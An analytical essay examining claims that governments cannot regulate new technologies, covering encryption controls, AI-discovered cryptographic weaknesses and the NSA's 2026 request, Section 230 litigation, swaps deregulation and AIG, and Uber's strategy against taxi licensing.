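Hardly anybody outside the government bought Clipper telephones. But the scheme was voluntary, and Congress never banned other ciphers. Clipper's failure shows that people will not choose encryption the police can unlock when better encryption is available. It is weak evidence of what a ban would have done.

American export rules classed strong encryption as a weapon, so companies generally needed a licence to sell it abroad. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version elsewhere. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using spare computing time on borrowed machines. The controls also failed to stop foreigners from making their own encryption products. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 of them, from 35 countries outside the United States.

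Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish a cipher he had written. It told him he needed an arms dealer's licence, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel, who later heard the Napster case, ruled that computer code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed two to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, companies could sell strong encryption to most of the world after a single technical review, and programmers could post free code after sending the government a notice.

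Bernstein's case therefore never produced a final ruling from the appeals court. Software companies had also lobbied hard against export rules that lost them foreign customers, and nobody can say how much the lawsuit and the lobbying each contributed to the government's decision to relax those rules.

While the controls lasted, they affected ordinary users because large companies obeyed them. In 2015, researchers found that about a third of encrypted websites could still be tricked into using the weak keys of the 1990s. The claim that governments could not keep strong encryption from people who wanted it **held**, but the broader claim that governments could not influence the encryption most people used **failed**.

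Police also found ways to read encrypted messages without breaking the encryption. In 2020 French investigators put spyware on the handsets of EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals, and read the messages on the phones themselves. The encryption was strong, but the criminals had all bought their phones from the same supplier, so police could target them together. By 2023 police had made more than 6,500 arrests.

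### Apple and the scanning of messages

Most people now get encryption from a few large companies, so governments can also try to get access to encrypted data through those companies. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys only on customers' devices. Apple said it would never build a back door, and in February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. In August the American intelligence chief said Britain had dropped the demand, which had covered users worldwide. In October the press reported a new order limited to British users.

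One government had thus made the strongest protection unavailable to millions of people without breaking any cipher. Users could still encrypt files with free software before uploading them, but few people go to the trouble.

A 2022 European Commission proposal would also work through companies, by letting authorities order messaging services to look for sexual abuse of children. With end-to-end encryption, the company cannot read messages in transit, so the app would have to check each picture on the phone before encrypting it, for example by comparing it with a list of known images. Cryptographers objected that a government could later add other material to the list. In November 2025 the member governments agreed on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning. They had backed away for political reasons, before anyone could find out how many offenders would switch to another app.

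### The NSA's request in 2026

The most recent attempt concerns unpublished discoveries. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knew, impractical to solve. Someone who finds a faster way to solve them does not have to try every key. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different problems. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare as advising organisations to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect web traffic and online banking, could be at risk.

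The next day Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to the report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see important findings first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirmed the request but said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

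The joint statement did not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This broad denial does not rule out a narrow request about cryptography.

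The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." What happened in the 1990s supports his view, but PGP was already on thousands of computers when Customs began investigating, whereas only a few companies hold these findings, and the government can contact them directly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to make such decisions.

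But secrecy may not last long enough to help. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and other organisations will probably take longer. If foreign laboratories are equally close behind in codebreaking, they could find the weaknesses before most of the world has replaced the old ciphers. No one has yet tested whether the government can contain this kind of knowledge.

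### Is the missing intermediary the whole explanation?

Courts and agencies had the least success where people could copy something for free without relying on a company that could refuse them. Gnutella users could copy songs this way, and PGP users could copy encryption software. Governments or courts did change what companies did, including Napster, Spotify, Apple and EncroChat.

The case of Cox Communications, a large American internet provider, seems to contradict this. File sharers need an internet connection, and a provider knows its customers' names and can cut them off. Over about two years, Cox received more than 160,000 infringement notices on behalf of record companies and disconnected 32 customers for infringement. In 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications,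 Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, not merely for selling internet access to people it knows are infringing.

An intermediary is therefore of little use to the law unless it has a legal duty to act. The Court was interpreting copyright law, though, and did not find that Cox could not police its customers. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, would have kept a wider form of liability. Congress could create one, but it would have to decide whether a household should lose its internet connection because one member copied films.

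British courts have given providers a narrower duty, ordering them since 2011 to block particular piracy sites. Economists who tracked British users found that blocking The Pirate Bay alone achieved little, because people went to other sites. When courts ordered dozens of sites blocked at once, some users began paying for legal services.

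## What happened when governments accepted the claim and held back?

Governments tried to enforce the law on file sharing and encryption, and learned how far it reached. In two other fields, the United States mostly chose not to try. In 1996 Congress exempted online services from most liability for what their users post, and in 2000 it barred regulators from overseeing a huge market in private financial contracts. Some advocates of restraint said that government could not regulate these fields. The fact that it often didn't regulate them afterwards does not prove that it couldn't have.

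A claim that an institution cannot govern a technology can become true because people believe it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of belief a self-fulfilling prophecy, giving the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, legislators who believe that an agency or court cannot govern a technology have little reason to give it powers, staff or data. The institution then learns little about the technology while firms build businesses on the assumption that nobody will regulate them, so it is unprepared when harm comes.

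If people predict that an institution will fail and it does, that alone does not show that withholding powers from it caused the failure. The institution must also have been able to do better with the powers it lacked. The best check is whether it does better if somebody later restores them.

### The Prodigy ruling and Section 230

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an online service with about two million subscribers, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. Under libel law, a newspaper was responsible for whatever it printed, but a bookshop was responsible only if it knew or had reason to know what a book contained. In 1991 a federal judge had treated CompuServe like a bookshop because it did not review what people posted. In May 1995 a New York trial judge, Stuart Ain, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because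 it advertised itself as a family service, blocked obscene words and had volunteers who removed offensive messages.

Online services now had a reason to stop removing offensive messages, since removing some could make them liable for the rest. Members of Congress Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote what became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to reverse the ruling. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes the "perverse incentive" that worried Congress and lists exceptions to the section, including federal criminal law and intellectual property.

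Congress was mainly correcting a bad rule. Cox told the House that he did not want a "Federal Computer Commission", but that is a view about what government should do, not what it can do. The courts might have corrected the rule themselves. In 1999 New York's highest court held, without relying on Section 230, that Prodigy was not the publisher of vulgar messages an impostor had sent through its service in a teenage Boy Scout's name. The court compared Prodigy to a telephone company. But that decision came four and a half years after Ain's ruling, a long wait for a young industry, and courts in other states might have disagreed.

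### How the exemption grew

A case brought by Kenneth Zeran of Seattle made Section 230 much broader. In April 1995, days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, somebody posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and gave Zeran's telephone number. He received death threats and, at worst, an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first message after he complained, but others appeared. He argued that, because he had complained, AOL was now like a bookshop that knew what it was selling.

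In November 1997 a federal appeals court ruled against Zeran in *Zeran v. America Online*. Judge Harvie Wilkinson held that Section 230 protects a service even after somebody has told it about a libel. Otherwise, he reasoned, the service would have to investigate every complaint quickly, an "impossible burden" given the number of messages online. It would usually delete the message, because it could be held liable only for leaving it up.

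A year later Congress created a system much like the one Wilkinson had thought impossible. Under a 1998 copyright statute, a website that hosts users' material can lose its protection from damages if it ignores a valid complaint about an infringing copy. Large companies have since handled enormous numbers of these complaints, so the burden was not impossible. Libels are harder to judge than copies, though, and companies often delete lawful material to be safe, as Wilkinson feared.

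Other appeals courts adopted his reading. Judges then dismissed most cases about users' posts at the start, so they had few chances to work out what a careful online service ought to do. A claim that courts cannot govern a new technology would fulfill itself in this way, because courts develop the common law only by deciding cases.

### The 1997 Framework

President Clinton's administration extended the policy of restraint to all online business. The Wilson Quarterly contrasts this with Vice President-elect Al Gore's statement in December 1992 that the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks. In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, written by presidential adviser Ira Magaziner, which said that the private sector should lead. Magaziner called the framework a government commitment not to act, according to the law-firm newsletter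 *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

The Framework combined a preference for markets with an appeal to the pacing problem. It warned that attempts to regulate were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if written for a particular technology. It also said nobody should assume the rules for telephones, radio and television would fit the internet. It preferred to watch experiments in electronic payments case by case because timely and appropriate policy would be hard to write. But it still expected government to prevent fraud and protect intellectual property and privacy.

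Clinton told the heads of government agencies to follow these principles, in a directive printed in the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, soon lost patience with industry self-regulation. In 2000 it surveyed a random sample of commercial websites and found that only 20% met all four of its basic privacy standards even in part. It asked Congress for a privacy statute and the power to write detailed rules, but Congress provided neither. Partly as a result, the commission was weak on privacy in the following years.

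### Did restraint help the industry grow?

The industry grew. The Framework predicted that internet commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. Americans bought about $28 billion of retail goods online in 2000 and about $1.2 trillion in 2024. The law professor Anupam Chander has argued that lenient rules on liability, copyright and privacy explain why Silicon Valley's companies beat their European and Asian rivals. *The Economist* similarly complained about European over-regulation in a passage reproduced in *intermediary liability*, a collection of posts from the technology news site Techdirt.

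The comparison with Europe is hard to interpret. Since 2000 European law has also protected websites that host other people's material, unless they know that it is illegal and leave it up. European companies had less venture capital than American ones and had to sell in many languages. China made its platforms police their users and still produced Alibaba and Tencent, although it kept out many of their American competitors.

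Better evidence comes from copyright law. In 2008 an American appeals court ruled that a cable company did not infringe by storing recordings for its customers, which reduced the legal risk for cloud computing. The economist Josh Lerner compared investment in American and European cloud companies before and after the ruling. He estimated that the ruling led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra investment in the American companies over two and a half years. Section 230 probably had a similar effect on sites that depend on users' posts, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

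### Harms without a remedy

Zeran never found out who had posted the advertisements. In theory a victim can sue the person responsible, but this is little help if that person is anonymous or has no money.

Matthew Herrick of New York knew that his former boyfriend was using fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send men to Herrick's home and workplace. More than a thousand came. Herrick and others sent Grindr dozens of complaints. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred nearly all his claims against the company, so no jury considered whether Grindr should have done more.

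Three women who said that traffickers had advertised them on the classified-advertising site Backpage when they were minors lost in another appeals court in 2016. Two years later, Congress added an exception for sex trafficking to Section 230. Five days before the president signed the amendment, prosecutors seized Backpage using ordinary federal criminal law, which Section 230 had never blocked. Existing law was strong enough to close the site, but the victims had to rely on prosecutors to enforce it.

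### Where Section 230 stands in 2026

The exemption still applies in many cases. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudulent investment ads on Meta's platforms because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the ads (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*).

Other plaintiffs have got around it by suing over how a product works. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which a young woman's lawyers attacked endless scrolling, constant notifications, autoplaying videos and beauty filters. The jury awarded her $6 million against Meta and YouTube. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million in Landmark* (2026).

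In June the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to order a new trial. She ruled that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and noted that the jury was repeatedly told to ignore content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies are contesting the ruling. Design is hard to separate from content, because an endless feed can harm people only if it has content. In the related federal cases, the trial judge found that Section 230 did bar some claims about platform features. Under the usual test, as the Ninth Circuit describes it, a claim fails if it would require the company to monitor what other people post.

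The same court ruled on 10 August that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give companies a right to avoid a trial, so a company that loses an early motion must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services cannot afford years of litigation and will delete users' speech instead. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that courts have been steadily weakening the section while Congress debates repealing it.

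Sixteen days later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Meta would also limit children's daily use, stop notifications during school hours and let an independent auditor check the changes. The payments average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's revenue in 2025. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar terms. The settlement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

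These cases suggest that judges and juries could have dealt with some online harms much earlier, using the general law of negligence and consumer protection, but they do not show that courts would have done it well. The claim that courts could not handle disputes over users' posts is untested, because Section 230 became law less than nine months after the Prodigy ruling. We also don't know which of today's websites would exist if Zeran had won.

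### Brooksley Born's questions

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, the price of wheat or whether a company repays its debts. People trade standard derivatives on an exchange, while *over-the-counter* derivatives, which include most swaps, are private contracts between two parties.

American law required futures, a common kind of derivative, to trade on exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Banks feared that a court might class swaps as illegal off-exchange futures. In 1993 the CFTC exempted non-standard swaps negotiated between two parties. But by the mid-1990s dealers were using a common master agreement and swaps were becoming standardised, as Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* explains. It was therefore unclear again whether many swaps were legal.

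Brooksley Born, a lawyer with long experience of derivatives, became the CFTC's chair in 1996. On 7 May 1998 the agency published a list of questions about the market, including whether dealers should register, keep records and hold money in reserve. It proposed no rules. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns". Some, but not all, of the objections they and other officials made were incapacity claims.

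| Objection | What it amounted to | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| The CFTC might have no authority over swaps, and raising the question could make existing contracts unenforceable | The existing rules were unfit | Congress settled the question, first by excluding most swaps in 2000 and then by giving regulators authority in 2010 |
| Dealers would move to London | One country could not act alone | In 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries agreed on similar rules |
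| Professional investors could protect themselves | Government did not need to act | AIG's customers did protect themselves, by demanding cash that AIG did not have |

The worry about enforceability was reasonable, since a bank that had lost money on a swap might have used the inquiry as an excuse not to pay. That was a reason to clarify the law, but Congress could have done so without removing oversight. Greenspan made a much broader claim in his 2007 memoir, that markets had become too large, complex and fast for twentieth-century regulation.

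In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed while holding derivatives covering more than $1 trillion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a private rescue. Congress still barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps for six months. Born left in June 1999. That November, Greenspan, Levitt, the new Treasury secretary and Born's successor recommended excluding most swaps between professional investors from the CFTC's statute. Congress did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which Clinton signed in December 2000. The Act also kept the SEC from regulating most swaps in advance and stopped states from applying their gambling laws to them.

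### AIG

Economists usually measure the market by *notional value*, the amount on which the parties calculate their payments. Two companies that swap interest payments on $100 million never hand over the $100 million, so notional value greatly exaggerates the risk. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the worldwide total rose from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Replacing all the contracts outstanding that month at market prices would have cost about $20 trillion.

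The market might well have grown as fast without the Act. Notional value grew by about 30% a year over that period, which people often cite as an effect of the Act, but an industry survey of the main types shows growth of about 35% a year from 1990 to 1997, before the Act existed.

The insurance company American International Group (AIG) is better evidence. One of its units sold *credit default swaps*, in which the seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay if a debt goes bad. The unit covered about $79 billion of mortgage-related securities, and no regulator made it set money aside. A rule requiring reserves of 10%, for example, would have tied up about $8 billion before house prices fell, and AIG would probably have sold less cover. As the securities lost value in 2008, customers demanded cash under their contracts. On 16 September the government agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, and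 its total commitment later passed $180 billion. The government eventually got its money back with a profit.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel appointed by Congress, found that the law had barred state insurance regulators from overseeing these swaps even though they resembled insurance (Insurance Journal, 2011). This part of the case closely fits the self-fulfilling pattern, because state regulators had long experience of making insurers hold reserves and Congress had prevented them from applying it to swaps.

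Other parts fit less well. AIG had chosen a weak federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had authority over the whole group and later accepted some of the blame. State regulators did supervise AIG's insurance subsidiaries, which also lost about $20 billion by lending out securities and investing the proceeds in mortgage bonds.

### Did derivatives cause the financial crisis?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its report in January 2011. Its six-member majority concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had "contributed significantly" to the crisis and called the 2000 Act a "key turning point". It described three ways in which they had done so:

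- Credit default swaps made risky mortgage securities look safe, so investors bought more of them.
- Traders used the swaps to build *synthetic* securities, which were bets on mortgages that somebody else owned. One bad mortgage could therefore cause losses several times over.
- When the panic began, nobody could see which firms owed money to which, and the government rescued AIG for fear that its collapse would bring down others.

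The four Republican appointees dissented. In *Dissenting Statement*, Hennessey (2011) and two colleagues listed unregulated derivatives among several explanations that people had wrongly treated as the single cause of the crisis. Peter Wallison, who wrote separately, blamed government housing policy for lowering mortgage standards. He argued that AIG was an exception, since the commission had found no other company that failed because of its credit default swaps. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, similarly attributes most of the losses to ordinary borrowing and investments in mortgages.

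Hennessey's objection does not contradict the majority, which also named several causes. Gensler (2010), who then ran the CFTC, likewise said in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* that derivatives played a central role among many causes. Wallison's point about AIG is stronger, but it does not address the finding about synthetic securities, which could do damage without bankrupting the firms that sold the swaps. Levitt and Greenspan, who had supported the 2000 Act, later acknowledged that leaving credit default swaps unregulated had contributed to the crisis.

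The majority itself found that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it", which weakens the case against the Act. The Federal Reserve could have set mortgage standards but did not, and no derivatives law had stopped it. Falling house prices would have caused heavy losses even if Born had got her way. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the Act helped AIG take ruinous risks, but not the claim that the crisis could have been avoided without the Act.

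Regulators had also made some progress without new powers. From 2005 they pressed dealers to clear a backlog of unconfirmed trades and automate trade processing. The IMF agrees that derivatives contributed to the crisis but thinks these steps probably helped the market run more smoothly during it.

### What happened when the powers came back

In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act reversed the policy of 2000. It divided oversight of the swaps market between the CFTC and the SEC, and required dealers to register, report their trades, and put most standard swaps through clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the two parties and collects money from both in advance, so that one firm's failure is less likely to ruin the other. AIG had been able to sell its swaps without such a deposit.

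The CFTC wrote most of its rules within about three years. By 2017 clearing houses handled roughly three quarters of interest-rate derivatives worldwide, by notional value. The claim that existing agencies could not govern swaps therefore proved wrong. The SEC was much slower, and its reporting rules took effect only in November 2021. Eight months earlier, the investment firm Archegos had collapsed after using swaps to build up very large bets on a few companies' shares through several banks, none of which knew the full extent of its positions. The banks lost more than $10 billion.

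The CFTC's later success is only indirect evidence of what the agency could have done in 1998. After the crisis, it had a clear statute and political support, and foreign governments were writing similar rules. Born had none of these advantages, and Greenspan, Rubin and Levitt had helped keep her from getting the first two.

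## Did ride-hailing show that local licensing was obsolete?

Banks that traded swaps asked Congress to exempt them from the rules, but ride-hailing companies mostly started carrying passengers first and left officials to decide whether to stop them. Uber, the largest, launched in San Francisco in 2010. Its app matches a passenger with a nearby driver, sets the fare, charges the passenger's card and pays the driver after taking a share.

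Uber complained that the taxi industry had captured its regulators. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said there was "so much regulatory capture" that a company asking permission for something already legal would never get it, because officials gained nothing by agreeing (quoted in Techdirt's *Uber's CEO*). The claim could be true even though Uber stood to profit from it.

Uber's defenders also argued that the rules assumed older equipment. Passengers hailed taxis in the street or telephoned a radio dispatcher, while limousines had to be booked ahead under separate rules. Callander and Hoyt (2012) observed in *Uber 21st Century Technology Confronts 20th Century Regulation* that Uber fitted neither category. Posen (2023) complains more generally that such companies must obey rules written before anyone could have imagined them.

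Cities regulated fares and drivers partly because someone hailing a cab on the street cannot compare prices or find out who is driving. Ride-hailing apps show the price in advance, record the driver's name and route, and collect ratings from earlier passengers, so some of the old rules had lost part of their purpose. But passengers can learn little from a high rating about a driver's insurance, criminal record or brakes.

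### Was the taxi market as closed as Uber said?

Many cities did keep taxis scarce. New York limited their number in 1937, and from the 1940s until 1996 the total stayed at 11,787. Anyone who wanted to run a cab had to buy or rent one of the existing licences, called medallions, and by 2014 a medallion cost more than $1 million. At 5% interest, the buyer needed $50,000 a year in fares just to pay for the right to operate. Without the limit, that right would have cost almost nothing, so the price is good evidence that the limit kept out people who wanted to drive. But reckless lending had also pushed up the price. By 2018 medallions were selling for less than $200,000, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy one could not repay.

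Passengers gained from the new competition. Surveys in San Francisco in 2014 found that waits were shorter and more predictable for ride-hailing cars than for taxis. In Los Angeles, the researcher Anne Brown had students request about 1,700 rides and found that taxi companies were 73% more likely to cancel on black riders than on white riders. The gap was much smaller on the apps.

Peter Cohen and four other economists tried to estimate the gains in dollars. Uber raised its fares when demand was high, but it rounded the increase, so two passengers in nearly identical conditions might see a fare of 1.2 or 1.3 times the normal one. The economists compared how many passengers accepted each price to estimate how much more people would have paid. They concluded that passengers in four American cities gained $2.9 billion in 2015, about $1.60 for every dollar they spent. Uber supplied the data and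 employed two of the economists. The method also measures what riders would lose if the service vanished without warning, which is more than they would lose once they had time to make other plans.

These studies show that the service was better than what the old rules had produced, but not how much of the improvement came from escaping the rules. Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger found that UberX drivers in most of the cities they studied spent more of their working time with a passenger than taxi drivers did. They suggested several causes besides inefficient regulation, including better matching and flexible hours.

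Limits on taxis had also kept traffic down. Researchers who modelled San Francisco's streets estimated that weekday delays rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016, and would have risen by only 22% without ride-hailing.

### Launch first, change the law later

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) named the strategy Uber used to expand. A company practises regulatory entrepreneurship when it starts a business knowing that existing law stands in the way, and plans from the outset to get that law changed. Its business may not be lawful until the law changes, whereas most corporate lobbyists defend a business that is already legal.

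Ride-hailing companies began in a legal grey area, or created one by arguing that lawmakers could not have meant to cover a business that did not yet exist. In a January 2013 interview that Econlib reproduces, Uber's Travis Kalanick said the company had ignored cease-and-desist orders. The only way to enforce one was to go to court, he said, "and we never went to court." When France outlawed Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, the company paid the drivers' fines. In 2017 *The New York Times* revealed that Uber had used software to identify enforcement officers in cities such as Portland, Oregon, and show them fake cars in the app.

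The company then tries to grow so fast that a ban would anger too many voters. Uber cut fares by a quarter in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid its drivers the difference.

Once Uber had enough customers, it asked them to lobby for it. After Virginia ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them wrote to him. It also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary told officials to leave Uber's drivers alone. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that predicted a 25-minute wait under his plan and led users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 e-mails in five days, and the mayor dropped the proposal.

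Barry and Pollman see some merit in this. A limit on taxis benefits each licence owner greatly but harms each passenger only slightly, so passengers seldom organise against it. A company with an app can organise them easily. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), a reply to their work, likewise finds opportunities for "democratic feedback". But in New York, the prediction of a 25-minute wait came from the company seeking signatures. Barry and Pollman also warn that these firms will campaign for their own interests, whether or not those serve the public.

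The tactic also makes it easy to mistake unwilling regulators for incapable ones. In early 2013 Uber still worked mainly with licensed limousine drivers, while its rivals Lyft and Sidecar used unlicensed people driving their own cars. In a policy paper that April, Uber (2013) wrote that these rivals were betting that most regulators would be "unable to act or enforce in time". It said it would copy them wherever they had operated for 30 days without enforcement, which it would treat as "tacit approval". But in the same paper Uber complained that Austin and Philadelphia had enforced their rules aggressively, and said that regulators in New York, Chicago and several other places had chosen not to. Since two cities could enforce the law, the others' inaction was probably a choice.

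### California's new category

The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses limousines throughout the state, had issued $20,000 citations to Uber, Lyft and Sidecar for operating without authority. It opened a rulemaking in December 2012 and finished it nine months later.

Uber argued that it was a software company, comparing itself with Google, which had not become an electricity company by making PowerMeter, a tool that showed people how much power they used. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) rejects the comparison because Google took no money from PowerMeter users, whereas Uber, doing the job of a limousine company's dispatch office, collected the fare and kept part of it.

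Lyft and Sidecar said that their passengers' payments were voluntary. The commission responded by citing its own 1965 ruling against a skating rink owner who planned to drive customers to the rink. It had held that even a free ride counted as paid transport if it brought in business.

A harder question was whether an app ride was "prearranged", as state law required for limousines. An international association of transport regulators had proposed a minimum of 30 minutes between request and pick-up, which would have removed most of the app's advantage. The commission decided that sending one's location through the app was enough to count as prearrangement.

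It then used powers it already had to create a new kind of licence, for a "transportation network company". The company, not each driver, needs a permit, and must check drivers' criminal records, train them and insure their trips. The commission said it was "confident in its ability to protect public safety" despite rapid technological change. Uber welcomed the draft in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013). San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, objected in its *Comments to the Proposed Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations* (2013) that the companies would be enforcing critical safety rules on themselves.

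The new rules soon proved incomplete. On 31 December 2013 a driver who was logged in to Uber but had no passenger struck and killed a six-year-old girl, Sofia Liu, in San Francisco. Uber said he had not been providing its service at the time. The following year the legislature required insurance whenever a driver had the app on.

### How cities lost control

Most American states passed ride-hailing laws over the next few years, and many of these laws barred cities from making their own rules. Austin lost its power to regulate ride-hailing this way. In 2015 its council required drivers to give fingerprints for background checks. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace the rule, lost it in May 2016 and left the city. Smaller companies moved in and complied. A year later the Texas legislature replaced the cities' rules with a state law that did not require fingerprints,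 and Uber and Lyft returned.

Austin was able to regulate ride-hailing, with its voters' support, until the state took away its power to do so. Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call the wider American pattern "disruptive regulation", in which a newcomer ignores the existing rules without getting them repealed, then obtains separate rules for itself while taxis stay under the old ones. They argue that Uber largely captured the regulatory process, much as Uber had accused the taxi industry of doing.

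### Was Uber a transport company in Europe?

A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber in 2014 for competing unfairly without licences. According to the legal scholar Ilda Durri, Uber replied that its app was only a technical platform and therefore an "information society service". European law generally forbids governments from requiring such services to get permission in advance, so accepting Uber's description could have decided the case.

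In December 2017 the EU's highest court ruled against Uber, finding that it provided transport, which each country could regulate. In *The service provided by Uber connecting individuals with non-professional drivers* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the app was indispensable to both drivers and passengers, and that Uber had decisive influence over how the drivers worked. Two years later the court classed the home-rental company Airbnb as an information society service, partly because it did not set its hosts' prices. In both cases the judges considered what the company controlled, not just whether it used an app.

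Uber had already withdrawn its service with unlicensed drivers from Spain and France, and it went on to work with licensed drivers there. The licence requirement thus survived in both countries, but in 2023 the same EU court ruled that Barcelona could not limit private-hire cars to one for every 30 taxis merely to keep taxis profitable.

### What did the companies owe their drivers?

Uber's British contracts described drivers as independent businesses that bought technology from it. In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court applied a law that Parliament had written in the 1990s for work of every kind, and unanimously held that the drivers were "workers". This category in British law falls between employees and the self-employed, and carries rights to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The judges based their decision on the working arrangements rather than the contracts. Uber set the fares, penalised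 drivers who turned down too many trips and could remove those with low ratings.

The case ended more than four years after the drivers won their first ruling in 2016. Uber then promised its 70,000 British drivers the minimum wage, but only from the moment they accepted a trip, whereas the court had also counted the time they spent waiting for one.

California's drivers had a different result. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court adopted a strict test for independent contractors, and in 2019 the legislature extended it. To treat a worker as a contractor, a company had to prove that the worker was free of its control, did work outside its usual business and had an independent trade in that kind of work. A ride-hailing company could hardly prove that driving passengers was outside its usual business, and in October 2020 an appeals court ordered Uber and Lyft to stop misclassifying their drivers.

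Two weeks later, voters passed Proposition 22 with 58.6% of the vote. It made app drivers contractors but gave them minimum earnings, accident insurance and help with the cost of health insurance. The companies, together with delivery firms, had spent about $200 million supporting it. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths vote in each house (70 of 80 Assembly members and 35 of 40 senators), and cannot change the drivers' status without another public vote.

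Drivers and a trade union argued that voters could not take away workers' compensation, the state's insurance for injuries at work, because the constitution gives the legislature "unlimited" power over it. In *Castellanos v. State of California*, Liu (2024) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that voters share this power. He left open whether Proposition 22 can stop the legislature from restoring the insurance later. In 2025 the legislature gave drivers the right to unionise without changing their employment status. Lawmakers therefore have less power here than in 2019 because of a law the companies paid to promote and most voters approved, not because of the technology.

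The European Union, by contrast, adopted a platform-work directive in October 2024 that requires member states to presume a person is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only a human may dismiss or suspend a worker. They cite a European Commission estimate that one in five of the EU's 43 million platform workers has the wrong employment status.

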